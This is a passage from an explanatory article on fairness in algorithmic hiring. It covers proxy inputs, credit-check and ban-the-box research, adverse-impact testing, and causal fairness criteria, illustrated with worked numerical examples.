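The condition about escaping the ambiguous region fails in the earlier two-type example, where training never made a low type worth hiring. Even with zero errors, able people in the 60-hour example may do up to 40 hours of training they don't need. If some can't afford it, the employer will wrongly reject them.

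When these conditions don't hold, Góis and colleagues split the remaining error into bias, which comes from relying on relationships that have changed, and the error added by not using all the available inputs. They measure error with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

Suppose all applicants have the same training, half are high types, and a correlational feature identified type correctly 80% of the time when the employer built its model. The table shows how the two terms trade off if the feature's accuracy is different for new applicants and the employer doesn't retrain the model.

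| Accuracy among new applicants | Bias from using the feature (bits) | Cost of ignoring it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 66% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0 |

The feature improves predictions as long as its accuracy stays above about 66%. If everyone copies it, its accuracy falls to 50%, and the employer would do better to ignore it. Retraining would remove the bias, but the employer would first have to wait to see how the new hires perform.

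Góis and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data. They also assume that the hidden factor affects the outcome and the correlational inputs but not the causal ones. In hiring, ability probably affects who takes a course, so the relationship between training and performance can change too. Reddy and colleagues assume that hidden causes affect all kinds of inputs, which seems more realistic.

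### How to test a screening model

An employer can test its own model much as Nastl and Hardt tested theirs. It needs performance records from groups of staff who differ in roughly the way future applicants will differ from past ones. If it plans to open new offices, it should leave one existing site out of the training data and test the model there. If it plans to use the model for several years, it should train on earlier hires and test on later ones. If it is about to recruit through a new job board, it should leave out the people who came from one of its current sources and test on them.

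The employer should build one model with only the causal inputs, one with all the inputs, and one with all the inputs except the disputed one. The all-inputs model may beat the causal-only model because of some other input, so the employer needs the third model to measure how much the disputed input adds. Nastl and Hardt adjusted their models using only data from the old population. An employer should do the same, because the held-out site is no longer a fair test once the employer has adjusted a model to suit it.

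The employer should then repeat the test, holding out each site in turn. Suppose the causal-only rule has a validity of 0.38 at all four sites, while the all-features rule has validities of 0.46, 0.45 and 0.44 at three sites but only 0.31 at the fourth. With the earlier figures for the value of staff and the share of applicants hired, the all-features rule is worth about $980 more per hire per year than the causal-only rule on average, but about $1,960 less at the fourth site. Before using the all-features rule in a new office, the employer should find out how the fourth site differs from the others and whether the new office shares that difference.

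Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. Suppose two rules classify 400 held-out staff as good or poor performers and disagree on 60 of them. The all-features rule classifies 36 of those 60 correctly and the causal-only rule 24. The all-features rule is therefore three percentage points more accurate overall, but two equally good rules would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. The employer could combine results from several sites, or give the disputed input less weight until there is more evidence.

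A held-out test includes only people the employer hired, so its results may not reflect how the rules would perform among all applicants. And if past applicants had no reason to copy an input, the records can't show what will happen when they do. The employer should therefore use an input that passes the test at a few sites first.

After launch, the employer should track the share of applicants who have the feature, but the same rise in that share can accompany either a gain or a loss. In the two-type example, half of all applicants have the feature. Suppose the share rises to 65%. If this is because high types now make up 75% of applicants, then 92% of those with the feature are high types, and the firm earns 0.25 per applicant instead of 0.10. If it is because half of the low types now have the feature, only 62% of those with it are high types, and the firm loses 0.05 per applicant.

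To tell them apart, the employer has to check how new hires perform. Early measures, such as errors in the first month, can give a warning before full performance reviews. The employer should also hire a few people who lack the feature, for comparison, and decide in advance when to stop using the feature. The firm in the example should stop once the share of high types among applicants with the feature falls below its cut-off of two thirds.

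## Who gains and who loses when a proxy is removed

An employer may drop an input because one demographic group has it less often than another. This can hurt the group that has it less often, because the employer will then rely more heavily on its other inputs, and that group may be even further behind on those.

The usual measure of the effect is the adverse-impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and US regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

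### When the credential is the obstacle

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a firm that hires anyone with more than a 60% chance of being a high type. Of the applicants with a relevant credential, 80% are high types, compared with 40% of the rest. The credential is a causal feature, but it costs money to get. In group A, 60 people have it, compared with 20 in group B.

If the firm uses only the credential, it hires those 60 and 20, for an adverse-impact ratio of 0.33. It also rejects 32 high types from group B, twice as many high types as it hires from that group.

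Now suppose the firm can also see a correlational signal that 80% of high types and 20% of low types have, in both groups.

| Applicant has | Chance of being a high type | Number in group A | Number in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and signal | 94% | 40.8 | 13.6 |
| Credential only | 50% | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| Signal only | 73% | 17.6 | 35.2 |
| Neither | 14% | 22.4 | 44.8 |

The firm now hires everyone with the signal and nobody else, on average 58.4 people from group A and 48.8 from group B. The ratio of group B hires to group A hires rises to 0.84. The firm finds 80% of the high types in each group, up from 75% in group A and 33% in group B when it used the credential alone. Credential holders without the signal lose out, and most of them are in group A.

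The signal is a group proxy because more people in group A have it. An employer that deleted every input correlated with group membership would therefore delete both inputs. An employer that deleted only the signal, because it doesn't affect productivity, would lower the ratio back to 0.33.

Dropping the signal also cuts the firm's profit by 37%, from $2,528 to $1,600, if a high type is worth $40 more than the wage and a low type $60 less, which gives the 60% cut-off.

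### When the signal is the obstacle

Suppose instead that 40 people in each group hold the credential, so both groups have 56 high types. The signal is now half as common in group B, where 40% of high types and 10% of low types have it. For example, the signal could be using a new browser, and members of group B could be less likely to own a computer.

| Applicant has | Chance of being a high type, ignoring group | Chance in group A | Chance in group B | Number in group A | Number in group B |
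|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and signal | 94% | 94% | 94% | 27.2 | 13.6 |
| Credential only | 65% | 50% | 73% | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| Signal only | 73% | 73% | 73% | 26.4 | 13.2 |
| Neither | 24% | 14% | 31% | 33.6 | 46.8 |

A firm that uses only the credential hires 40 people from each group. If it adds the signal and ignores group membership, it hires everyone with the credential, the signal or both. That comes to 66.4 people from group A and 53.2 from group B, so the ratio of group B hires to group A hires falls from 1 to 0.80.

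Group B still gets more jobs when the firm uses the signal, 53.2 instead of 40. Without the signal, the firm would select from both groups at the same rate but hire fewer people from each, and its profit would fall by 24%.

The result for group B is different if the firm has a fixed number of jobs. With 80 vacancies and both inputs, the firm would first hire applicants who have both the credential and the signal, then fill the remaining jobs with applicants who have only the signal. It would hire about 53 people from group A and 27 from group B, for a ratio of 0.50. Dropping the signal would move 13 jobs from group A to group B. An employer therefore needs to know whether a better score would lead it to hire more people or only different ones.

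The firm could also keep the signal and interpret it differently for each group. Lacking the signal is stronger evidence against being a high type in group A, where most high types have it, than in group B, where most don't. The firm would therefore reject applicants with only the credential if they were in group A and hire them if they were in group B. It would hire 53.6 people from group A and 53.2 from group B, and its profit would rise from $2,104 to $2,232. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine this kind of correction for teachers' letters. Here, the firm would treat two applicants with identical records differently because of their group, which the law may not allow.

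### Bans on credit checks

Several US states have barred employers from using credit reports to screen applicants for most jobs. Critics argued that the practice hurt racial minorities, who tend to have worse credit. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans hurt Black job-seekers. Their job-finding rate fell by 3 percentage points, and involuntary separations among Black new hires rose by 4 points.

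Bartik and Nelson used a national household survey and state unemployment insurance records to compare places, periods and kinds of job that the bans did and didn't cover, according to Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, which reprints the abstract of an earlier draft. In that draft, they estimated that Black job-finding fell by 7 to 16 log points, or roughly 7% to 15%.

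Bartik and Nelson's explanation is that employers learn less from their other screening tools when the applicant is Black. They estimate that the random error in tools such as interviews is about 60% larger for Black job-seekers than for White ones. Removing a signal most harms the group for whom it was most precise relative to other screening tools, even if that group scores worse on it.

Suppose two groups are equally able, and the error in an interview is as large as the spread of ability for White applicants and 60% larger for Black applicants. An employer that knows this will estimate that a White applicant who interviews one point above average is half a point above average in ability, but that a Black applicant with the same interview is only 0.28 points above. If it hires people whose estimated ability is at least 0.4 standard deviations above average, it hires 29% of White applicants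 and 23% of Black applicants. Adding a credit report that is equally precise for both groups raises these rates to 31% and 30%. Banning the report would lower the ratio of the Black hiring rate to the White hiring rate from 0.96 to 0.79.

In this example, the two groups have equally good credit. If Black applicants had worse credit than White applicants of the same ability, the report would also hurt them, just as the rarer signal hurt group B. Bartik and Nelson's results suggest that in practice the gain in precision mattered more than any such harm.

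The rise in involuntary separations fits their explanation, because employers with less information make more bad matches. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, by contrast, find that the bans helped financially distressed job-seekers, and they found no fall in the quality of matches. The two results can both be true, since many Black job-seekers have good credit and many people with bad credit are White. The disagreement over match quality is harder to settle because the studies follow different people.

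*No More Credit Score* (Shoag, 2016) also reports gains for people with poor credit. Employment rose among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores, especially in better-paid and government jobs. But employers began to ask for more education and experience in job advertisements. On balance, Black workers, people under 22 and people with middling-to-low credit scores did relatively worse. The same thing happened to group B when the firm dropped the signal and relied on the credential.

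Employers may also respond by creating fewer jobs. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2019) compares occupations that the bans covered with exempt ones, such as jobs where embezzling is easy, and finds that vacancies fell in the covered occupations. Vacancies in the two groups had not been diverging before the bans.

These comparisons can miss one argument for a ban. *Employer Credit Checks* (Corbae and Glover, 2024) models a poverty trap in which someone with bad credit struggles to find a job and can't repair their credit without one. In the model, a ban ends the trap. The 2023 version estimated that a ban would raise the job-finding rate of less productive workers by 1.7% and lower that of more productive workers by 1.3%, because good and bad credit risks would then apply for the same jobs. These effects are small and come from a calibrated model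 rather than a comparison between states.

### Hiding criminal records

"Ban the box" policies prevent employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms, often with a box to tick. Employers can still check later, usually after an interview or a conditional offer. Supporters expected the policies to help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a record.

Agan and Starr (*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, 2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted its ban-the-box policy in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and randomly assigned felony convictions to some applicants. Many companies had never asked about convictions,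 so the researchers could use them as a comparison group to account for other changes over the same period.

At companies that had to remove the criminal-record box from their applications, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. Employers that asked about records had been 63% more likely to call an applicant without one. Doleac and Hansen (2018) point out in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* that removing the box helped White applicants with convictions most. Employers seemed to treat all White applicants as if they had clean records. Black applicants with a conviction also did better than before, but those without one did worse.

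Agan and Starr think employers were relying on an exaggerated estimate of how many Black men have convictions. A rough calculation supports them. An earlier draft of their paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), reports that employers that asked about convictions called back about 8.4% of applicants with one and 13.6% of those without. If employers that can't ask average those two rates according to how common they think convictions are in each group, they would have to assume that about two thirds of the Black applicants and none of the White ones had a conviction to produce the observed change.

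The draft cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. If employers had guessed using those figures, the gap would have grown from 7% to only about 16%. The shares may be higher among young men applying for entry-level jobs, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

The employers did not seem to use every available clue. Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had a year's gap in employment, and whether they had finished high school or passed an equivalency test. A gap or an equivalency test could have suggested time in prison, but neither had a significant effect on callbacks.

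### Did fewer Black men get jobs?

A callback is only the first stage of hiring, and fictitious applicants can't take a job. Doleac and Hansen therefore studied employment, using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a national household survey. They compared places that adopted ban-the-box policies at different times and focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree.

They found that the policies reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points among these Black men and by 2.3 points among these Hispanic men, though the Hispanic result was less certain. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have a job, as did White men where the policy covered private firms. This suggests that employers were avoiding the people they thought most likely to have been in prison recently, more than they were avoiding Black workers in general. The losses were smaller where Black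 or Hispanic people made up more of the population, and larger when unemployment was high and employers could be more selective.

That finding has not held up well. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, corrects mistakes in how Doleac and Hansen recorded the laws. After the corrections, the result from the Current Population Survey stays about the same. But the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should make an effect of that size easier to detect, shows no significant effect. The difference between the two surveys is too large to be chance, and the paper doesn't fully explain it.

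*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) extended the Current Population Survey data to 2019 and found no consistent effect on young men of any race. For young Black men, employment fell by three to four points under the policies up to 2014, and rose by two points between 2014 and 2019. One possible reason for the difference is that employers had fewer applicants to choose from in the later period. But Kaestner and Wang trace the early fall to laws that covered only state government jobs. Almost no laws covered private employers before 2010. They suspect the early result is spurious, because laws limited to state jobs affect too few jobs to have had such a large effect.

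Weak enforcement may also explain why the laws had so little effect. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey that found 21% of businesses around Minneapolis and St. Paul still illegally had the question on their forms in 2016.

Campaigners had objected to the early studies from the start. NELP's *Racial Profiling in Hiring* called abandoning the policy because of them "the wrong conclusion". The evidence of racial discrimination in callbacks seems strong, but the evidence of lost jobs seems weak. Agan and Starr assigned names and records at random and observed how the same kinds of employer responded. Researchers studying employment have to detect a small effect in surveys that don't record whether anyone has a conviction.

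The policies may not do much for people with records, either. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examines the University of Texas Medical Branch, which removed the question about criminal records from its forms in 2014 and told interviewers not to ask. People with records received conditional offers at almost the same rate as before, though the rate may have fallen slightly for those convicted of drunk driving. Weiss and colleagues think managers gave more weight to personality traits that go with some offences. They had no data on race, and the results come from a single employer whose staff are unusually well educated.

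### What replaces the missing information

Employers replaced the lost signals in different ways. Under the credit-check bans, they asked for more education and experience. Under ban-the-box policies, they seem to have relied on race. The Texas managers may have relied on personality.

Giving employers more information can have the opposite effect. Doleac and Hansen cite work by Abigail Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. The tests let Black applicants who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed. By contrast, minority hiring hardly changed in the retail chain that introduced a job test.

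More information doesn't always help a group as a whole. Agan and Starr describe a study by Keith Finlay of states that put criminal records online. Black people without records did better, but the overall effect on young Black men appeared to be negative because those with records lost more.

An algorithm with no data on race can't make the kind of guess Agan and Starr observed, unless it can infer race from its other inputs. But if an employer deletes an input and retrains the model, the weight will move to the remaining inputs, such as education, experience or address. Recruiters who receive less information from the model may also fill the gap with their own guesses about the applicants it recommends. An employer that deletes an input should therefore compare selection rates both after the automated stage and after the final decision.

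### Deleting the proxy

The simplest remedy is to delete the input and retrain the model. This makes sense when the input reveals a lot about group membership and little about the job. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that recommends promotions without considering sex but penalises employees who take paternity leave.

In the two examples above, deleting the signal cost the firm 37% and 24% of its profit. The ratio worsened from 0.84 to 0.33 in one and improved from 0.80 to 1 in the other.

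Deleting a proxy can also fail when several inputs together reveal group membership. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which the outcome depended mainly on whether two yes-or-no inputs matched. Both were proxies for group membership. Deleting one and retraining raised a measure of disparity between the groups from 14.0% to 24.8%. Keeping both inputs and adjusting the disadvantaged group's data before scoring reduced it to zero.

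With free text there may be no end to the deletions, as the experiment on redacted master's applications showed.

### Training with the trait, then neutralising it

An employer can keep an input and remove only the part of its weight that comes from standing in for a protected trait. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to do this. The employer includes the protected trait when it trains the model:

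predicted performance = b₀ + b₁ × input + b₂ × group.

When the model scores applicants, it assigns everyone the same value for group, usually the average. Two applicants with the same other inputs therefore get the same score, whatever their group.

Suppose 80 of 100 past employees in group A and 20 of 100 in group B have some feature. In group A, 70% of those with the feature and 50% of those without it did well. In group B, the figures are 50% and 30%, perhaps because managers gave that group less help. Within each group, the share who did well is 20 percentage points higher among employees with the feature.

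Of the people with the feature, 66% did well, compared with 34% of those without it. A model without group membership as an input therefore gives the feature a weight of 32 points, 12 of them only because people with the feature are more often in group A. With Pope and Sydnor's method, the predictions are 60% and 40%, and the weight is the correct 20 points.

| Model | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Average squared error |
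|---|---|---|---|
| Feature included, group ignored | 59.6% | 40.4% | 0.224 |
| Group included in training, then neutralised | 56% | 44% | 0.228 |
| Feature deleted | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

Neutralising the group keeps 86% of the accuracy that the feature added but removes only about three eighths of the gap in average scores. The rest of the gap remains because group A has the feature more often and the feature predicts performance within each group.

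The lower weight changes who gets hired only if there are other inputs. Suppose that passing a work sample adds 25 points and that, within each group, people with and without the feature are equally likely to pass. In the model that ignores group membership, the feature adds 32 points, so someone who has only the feature ranks above someone who has only passed the work sample. Neutralising lowers the feature's weight below 25 and reverses that order, which mostly helps group B.

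Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from a US system that predicts which unemployed people will need help finding work. They report that it removes proxy effects and loses less accuracy than deleting the contentious inputs does. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) extends the idea to other kinds of model, including neural networks, by training them with the protected trait and then giving everyone the same value for it. Accuracy was close to an unrestricted model's, and slightly better in one case. No competing method did better on both accuracy and discrimination.

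Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, analyses a related rule that gives every applicant with the same inputs the same score, a weighted average of the scores that different groups would receive. The employer then has to use a single cut-off. Zhu proves that in a market stuck in an unfair equilibrium, this rule benefits the group that faces discrimination, and that the market stops changing only when it reaches a fair equilibrium.

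The method is much less useful when a signal means different things in different groups, as it did when group B had the signal half as often as group A. In that case, an applicant with only the credential has a 50% chance of being a high type in group A and a 73% chance in group B. Weighting the groups equally gives a score of 61%, just above the firm's cut-off, so the firm hires the same people as before.

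If the cut-off were 63%, neutralising would do harm. A model that ignores group membership scores these applicants at 65%, because most of them are in group B, and the firm would hire them. Neutralising would lower their score to 61%, so the firm would reject them and hire only people with the signal (53.6 from group A and 26.8 from group B). The ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. An employer should check whether an input predicts equally well in each group before using the method.

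The method also requires data on the protected traits of past employees. An employer needs legal advice before training a model on race or sex, even though an applicant's own group does not affect their score.

### Removing inputs until the rates pass

Vendors of hiring software have tended to use selection rates to decide which inputs to remove. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 vendors' public statements about their products. Some described testing a model for adverse impact, removing the inputs that contributed to it, and retraining and retesting the model until it passed.

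This procedure ignores why an input predicts performance, so it can remove a causal feature and keep a correlational one. For example, suppose the firm whose group B applicants held few credentials has 80 vacancies and fills them with the highest-scoring applicants, breaking ties at random.

| Inputs | Hired from group A | Hired from group B | Adverse-impact ratio | High types among the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
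| Credential only | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 64 |
| Credential and signal | 49.3 | 30.7 | 0.62 | 69.8 |
| Signal only | 43.6 | 36.4 | 0.84 | 66.9 |

A vendor that needs a ratio of at least 0.8 would delete the credential. The firm would lose about three good hires out of 80 compared with using both inputs, a fairly small loss for the improvement in the ratio. It would still make more good hires, and have a better ratio, than with a causal-only rule. But it would also turn away people with relevant training in favour of people with, say, the right browser, which others could easily copy.

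Selection rates in a small test can also mislead. If a model selects half of each group in the long run and the vendor tests it on 100 people from each, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 about one time in ten by chance. The vendor might then delete a useful input to fix a problem that didn't exist. It might also try different deletions until a biased model passed by chance. The vendor can reduce both risks by testing the final model on applicants it did not use to choose the inputs.

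A more recent measurement comes from the records of pymetrics, a vendor that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed. In those records, Bommasani and colleagues found recommendation rates for Black and White applicants between 2018 and 2022 that work out to a ratio of 0.90. The figure doesn't show how much accuracy pymetrics gave up to reach it, or what the ratio would have been otherwise.

An overall ratio can also hide large differences between jobs. If a vendor's model recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B for one job, and the reverse for another job with the same number of applicants, its overall ratio is 1. The ratio for each job is 0.67, and people who apply for only one of them don't benefit from the average.

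## Is prediction a good enough reason to use an input?

An employer may know that an input improves its hiring and still doubt whether it should reject people based on that input. Some writers think accuracy is enough, as long as someone checks what the model predicts and whom it selects. Others want to know what the input has to do with the job, or whether it carries the effects of race or sex into the score.

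### The case for accuracy

Accurate scores can find able people whom credentials miss. In the earlier example, few members of group B held the credential, but a second signal identified most of that group's high types. Kleinberg and colleagues studied a real case, New York judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. They report that ranking defendants by predicted risk with an algorithm could in principle let the city jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine in ten jail inmates, would benefit most.

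They also argue that discrimination should be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a manager, who may lie about a decision or not know the real reason for it. A second program, which they call the trainer, produces the program that scores applicants. People choose the outcome to predict, the sample of past cases and the set of inputs that the trainer receives. If the law makes firms keep all of this, an investigator can examine each choice and experiment with the scoring program.

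Suppose women score ten points lower than men when a hiring model predicts managers' ratings, but four points lower when it predicts sales. Predicting ratings instead of sales then accounts for six of the ten points. The other four could come from the inputs, the sample, or differences in applicants' earlier schooling. An investigator may therefore ask how an input affects the scores, but the employer doesn't have to explain why that input predicts the outcome.

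The main objection is that accuracy means little if the outcome being predicted is biased. A model that learned from managers who promoted lacrosse players will accurately predict whom those managers would promote. Kleinberg and colleagues would reply that this is a reason to change the outcome, and that an algorithm at least leaves a record of which outcome someone chose. Changing the outcome works if the employer has a better measure. If every available measure contains the same bias, the investigator can identify the problem but can't fix it by retraining. Kleinberg and colleagues also accept that without safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now.

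### The case for a job-related explanation

Even when a prediction is correct, acting on it can make an old injustice worse. Suppose lenders turned down an applicant's parents because of their race, and the applicant has a poor credit record partly because the family never had savings. People with such records may do slightly worse at the job. But an employer who rejects the applicant because of the record adds a second harm to the first and makes the record harder to repair. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

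In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Kim (2017) describes what she calls classification bias, in which algorithms "may sort or score workers in ways that worsen inequality or disadvantage" along lines such as race or sex (quoted in WashU's *Hiring data creates risk of workplace bias*, 2017). She warns that employers may rely on correlations with no causal basis and have little chance of discovering their mistakes.

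Unexplained inputs are also hard for applicants to contest. If a model wrongly records that someone lacks a forklift certificate, that person can produce the certificate. Someone rejected for using an old browser has no error to correct if the browser is in fact old. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish a model that nobody can inspect from one that people can inspect but can't make sense of, and publishing the rule solves only the first problem. Knowing the rule also doesn't help the applicant much. An applicant who lacks training can get some, but installing a new browser would improve the applicant's score without making them better at the job.

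Requiring an explanation has two problems. People can nearly always invent one, such as the claim that a browser measures initiative. A well-explained input can also do more harm than an unexplained one, as the credential did to group B. If past discrimination made members of that group less able to afford the credential, requiring it would compound that injustice too.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that an explanation gives applicants something to contest. If an employer says that a course matters because it teaches bookkeeping, an applicant can offer to take a bookkeeping test instead. Applicants can't propose a substitute for the browser until someone explains what it is a proxy for. This is a good argument against rejecting people solely because of an unexplained input. It is a weaker argument against using such an input only to give a second chance to applicants whom the other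 inputs would reject, although if the number of jobs is fixed, each person hired this way displaces someone else.

Kim has since become less confident in what individual applicants can do. In *Algorithmic Governance and Nondiscrimination Rights in the Workplace* (Kim, 2025), she argues that individual data rights are of limited use because algorithmic discrimination is systemic. A single rejected applicant can't see a pattern across thousands of decisions. She argues that broad regulatory oversight can help, and according to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), she wants it alongside discrimination law. Kim therefore agrees with Kleinberg and colleagues that outsiders should examine the whole system.

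### How group membership reaches the score

A different approach is to ask how an applicant's group came to affect the input. In this causal graph, an arrow means that changing one thing would change the other:

```
Group ───→ Training ───→ Performance
  │                          ↑
  └──────→ Browser ←──── Initiative
```

Suppose an employer scores applicants on their training and which browser they use. Training improves performance, but members of one group are less likely to be able to afford it. They are also less likely to own a computer, which makes them less likely to have a new browser. Initiative affects both browser choice and performance, but the employer can't observe it.

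Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction about someone fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, for an applicant with inputs x and group a, and any other group a′,

P(score would be y in group a | x, a) = P(score would be y in group a′ | x, a).

To check this, the employer has to infer the applicant's hidden traits from the record, work out what training and browser the same person would have had in the other group, and recalculate the score. Changing only the recorded race isn't enough. Kusner and colleagues show that a score is always fair in this sense if it uses only things that group membership doesn't affect. In the graph, initiative would qualify, but training and browser would not.

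An employer can sometimes meet the criterion by using information about which group an applicant belongs to. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose aggressive customers tend to buy red cars. People of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so charging extra for red cars overcharges them. The insurer can correct for this only if it takes customers' race into account.

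The same thing can happen with a typing test. Suppose members of group A score five points higher than equally skilled members of group B because they have used the software before. A model that has group as an input will learn to make the same prediction for a 65 from group A as for a 60 from group B. This model is counterfactually fair, because the person who scored 65 would have scored 60 in group B and received the same prediction. But it gives applicants from different groups different predictions when their test results are identical. Pope and Sydnor's method uses the same value of group for everyone, so it gives those applicants the same prediction and still ranks the 65 above the 60.

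Many employers would find it too strict to exclude every input that group membership affects, since that could exclude training. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) let the modeller label an input a "resolving variable" if the modeller accepts the effect of group membership on it as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, which accepted a smaller share of women than men because women applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women were slightly more likely to be accepted. Someone who treats choice of department as resolving will see no discrimination in the overall gap.

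In the graph, an employer that labels training a resolving variable can use it, but the path through the browser remains a problem. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's view, because every path from group to score is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. On the view they call benevolent, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a "proxy". They use that word more narrowly than usual, for things like a name or the language spoken at home that the modeller thinks shouldn't affect the score.

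Deleting such a proxy is enough only if the proxy doesn't affect the other inputs. If former managers gave people with foreign-sounding names worse references, the references stay biased after the employer deletes the names. The employer would have to keep the names to correct for the bias, just as the imaginary college needed data on race to correct teachers' letters.

Data alone can't show which treatment is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal graphs, one with unresolved discrimination and one without, can produce the same data. People who agree on the graph can still disagree about which variables to label as resolving. Labeling training as a resolving variable means accepting that the employer may act on unequal access to it, and someone worried about compounding injustice would dispute that.

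### Causing performance and being an effect of group

Whether an input makes people better at the job and whether group membership affects it are separate questions.

| | Group membership affects it | Group membership does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| It raises productivity | A useful course that one group can less often afford | A useful course that is free and equally easy for everyone to take |
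| It does not raise productivity | A new browser, where one group owns fewer computers | A new browser, where everyone has a computer and groups make the same choices |

A causal-only rule allows the inputs in the top row. Counterfactual fairness allows the inputs in the right-hand column, and allows the others only if the employer can remove the effect of group membership. An employer with a causal-only rule could therefore use the expensive course and fail counterfactual fairness, while one that required only counterfactual fairness could use the browser in the bottom right.

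An input can also reveal someone's group without being an effect of it. For example, a family's origin may influence both a person's ethnicity and their accent. Kusner and colleagues' definition would allow the family's origin as an input unless the employer protected it too. They suggest that the employer usually should, for example by protecting a mother's race along with her child's.

### When fairness requires a lottery

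Counterfactual fairness can leave an employer with no way to choose between applicants. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) simulates a college with 100,000 applicants. In its causal graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect applicants' preparation and their admissions test scores. The college sees only race and the test score, and wants more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged group. To satisfy counterfactual fairness, it has to admit everyone with the same probability.

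To prove this, suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance. The criterion requires this to equal the average chance of the people the applicant might have been in the other group. Nobody has more than a 90% chance, so the average can be 90% only if all of those people have exactly that chance. If the applicant might have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have a 90% chance. Everyone else in the applicant's own group must also match an average taken over the other group, so they have a 90% chance too. With fewer places, the chance is lower but still the same for everyone.

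The argument fails if changing applicants' group would shift all their scores by the same amount, as in the typing test. The college could then set a pass mark for each group, with the two differing by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could choose by age but still not by test score.

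An example shows what an employer loses by hiring by lottery. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 80 jobs, and 60 from group A and 40 from group B pass a test. Of those who pass, 80% would do the job well, compared with 40% of those who fail.

| Rule | Hired from group A | Hired from group B | Good hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Random choice among those who pass | 48 | 32 | 64 |
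| Best applicants from each group, with 41 places for group B | 39 | 41 | 63.6 |

Anyone who wants more good hires and more people from group B will prefer the last rule to the lottery, so economists call the lottery Pareto dominated. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, several causal fairness criteria lead to Pareto-dominated rules for almost every set of applicants. They describe this as leaving every stakeholder worse off, but they count only people with views about the overall result as stakeholders, which excludes the applicants from group A who lose a place under the new rule.

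The rule that beats the lottery also takes group membership into account. In this example, no rule that ignores group membership can produce both more good hires and more hires from group B than the lottery does. If the law forbids an employer to use group membership, the comparison is between the first two rows, and people who care about both aims could reasonably disagree about which is better.

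The more general proof covers criteria that don't require a lottery. One of these, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate, and also among those who wouldn't. Every policy that isn't dominated sets a cut-off for each group. Under the first requirement, one group's cut-off determines the other's, and the number of places then determines both, so at most one pair of cut-offs is possible. That pair would meet the second requirement only by a coincidence that a slight change in the applicants would break.

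Only the least demanding criterion studied can sometimes avoid being dominated. It requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. Even this criterion is dominated in some common cases where the disadvantaged group has a lower average graduation rate.

### Replies to the lottery result

Ricardo Silva, who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that it should apply to predictions and not to final decisions. He says a college can predict how well applicants will do and then consider other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. Silva was answering Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), who argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the criterion amounts to little more than making predictions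 independent of group. Silva shows that a prediction can have the same distribution in both groups and still change for an individual who changes group.

If predictions are separated from decisions, the final decision need not be a lottery. But if a fair prediction has to give everyone in the simulated college the same score, the score can't help the college choose whom to admit. To get a useful score, the college must make stronger assumptions about how each person's result would have changed, and Silva accepts that experiments can't confirm all such assumptions.

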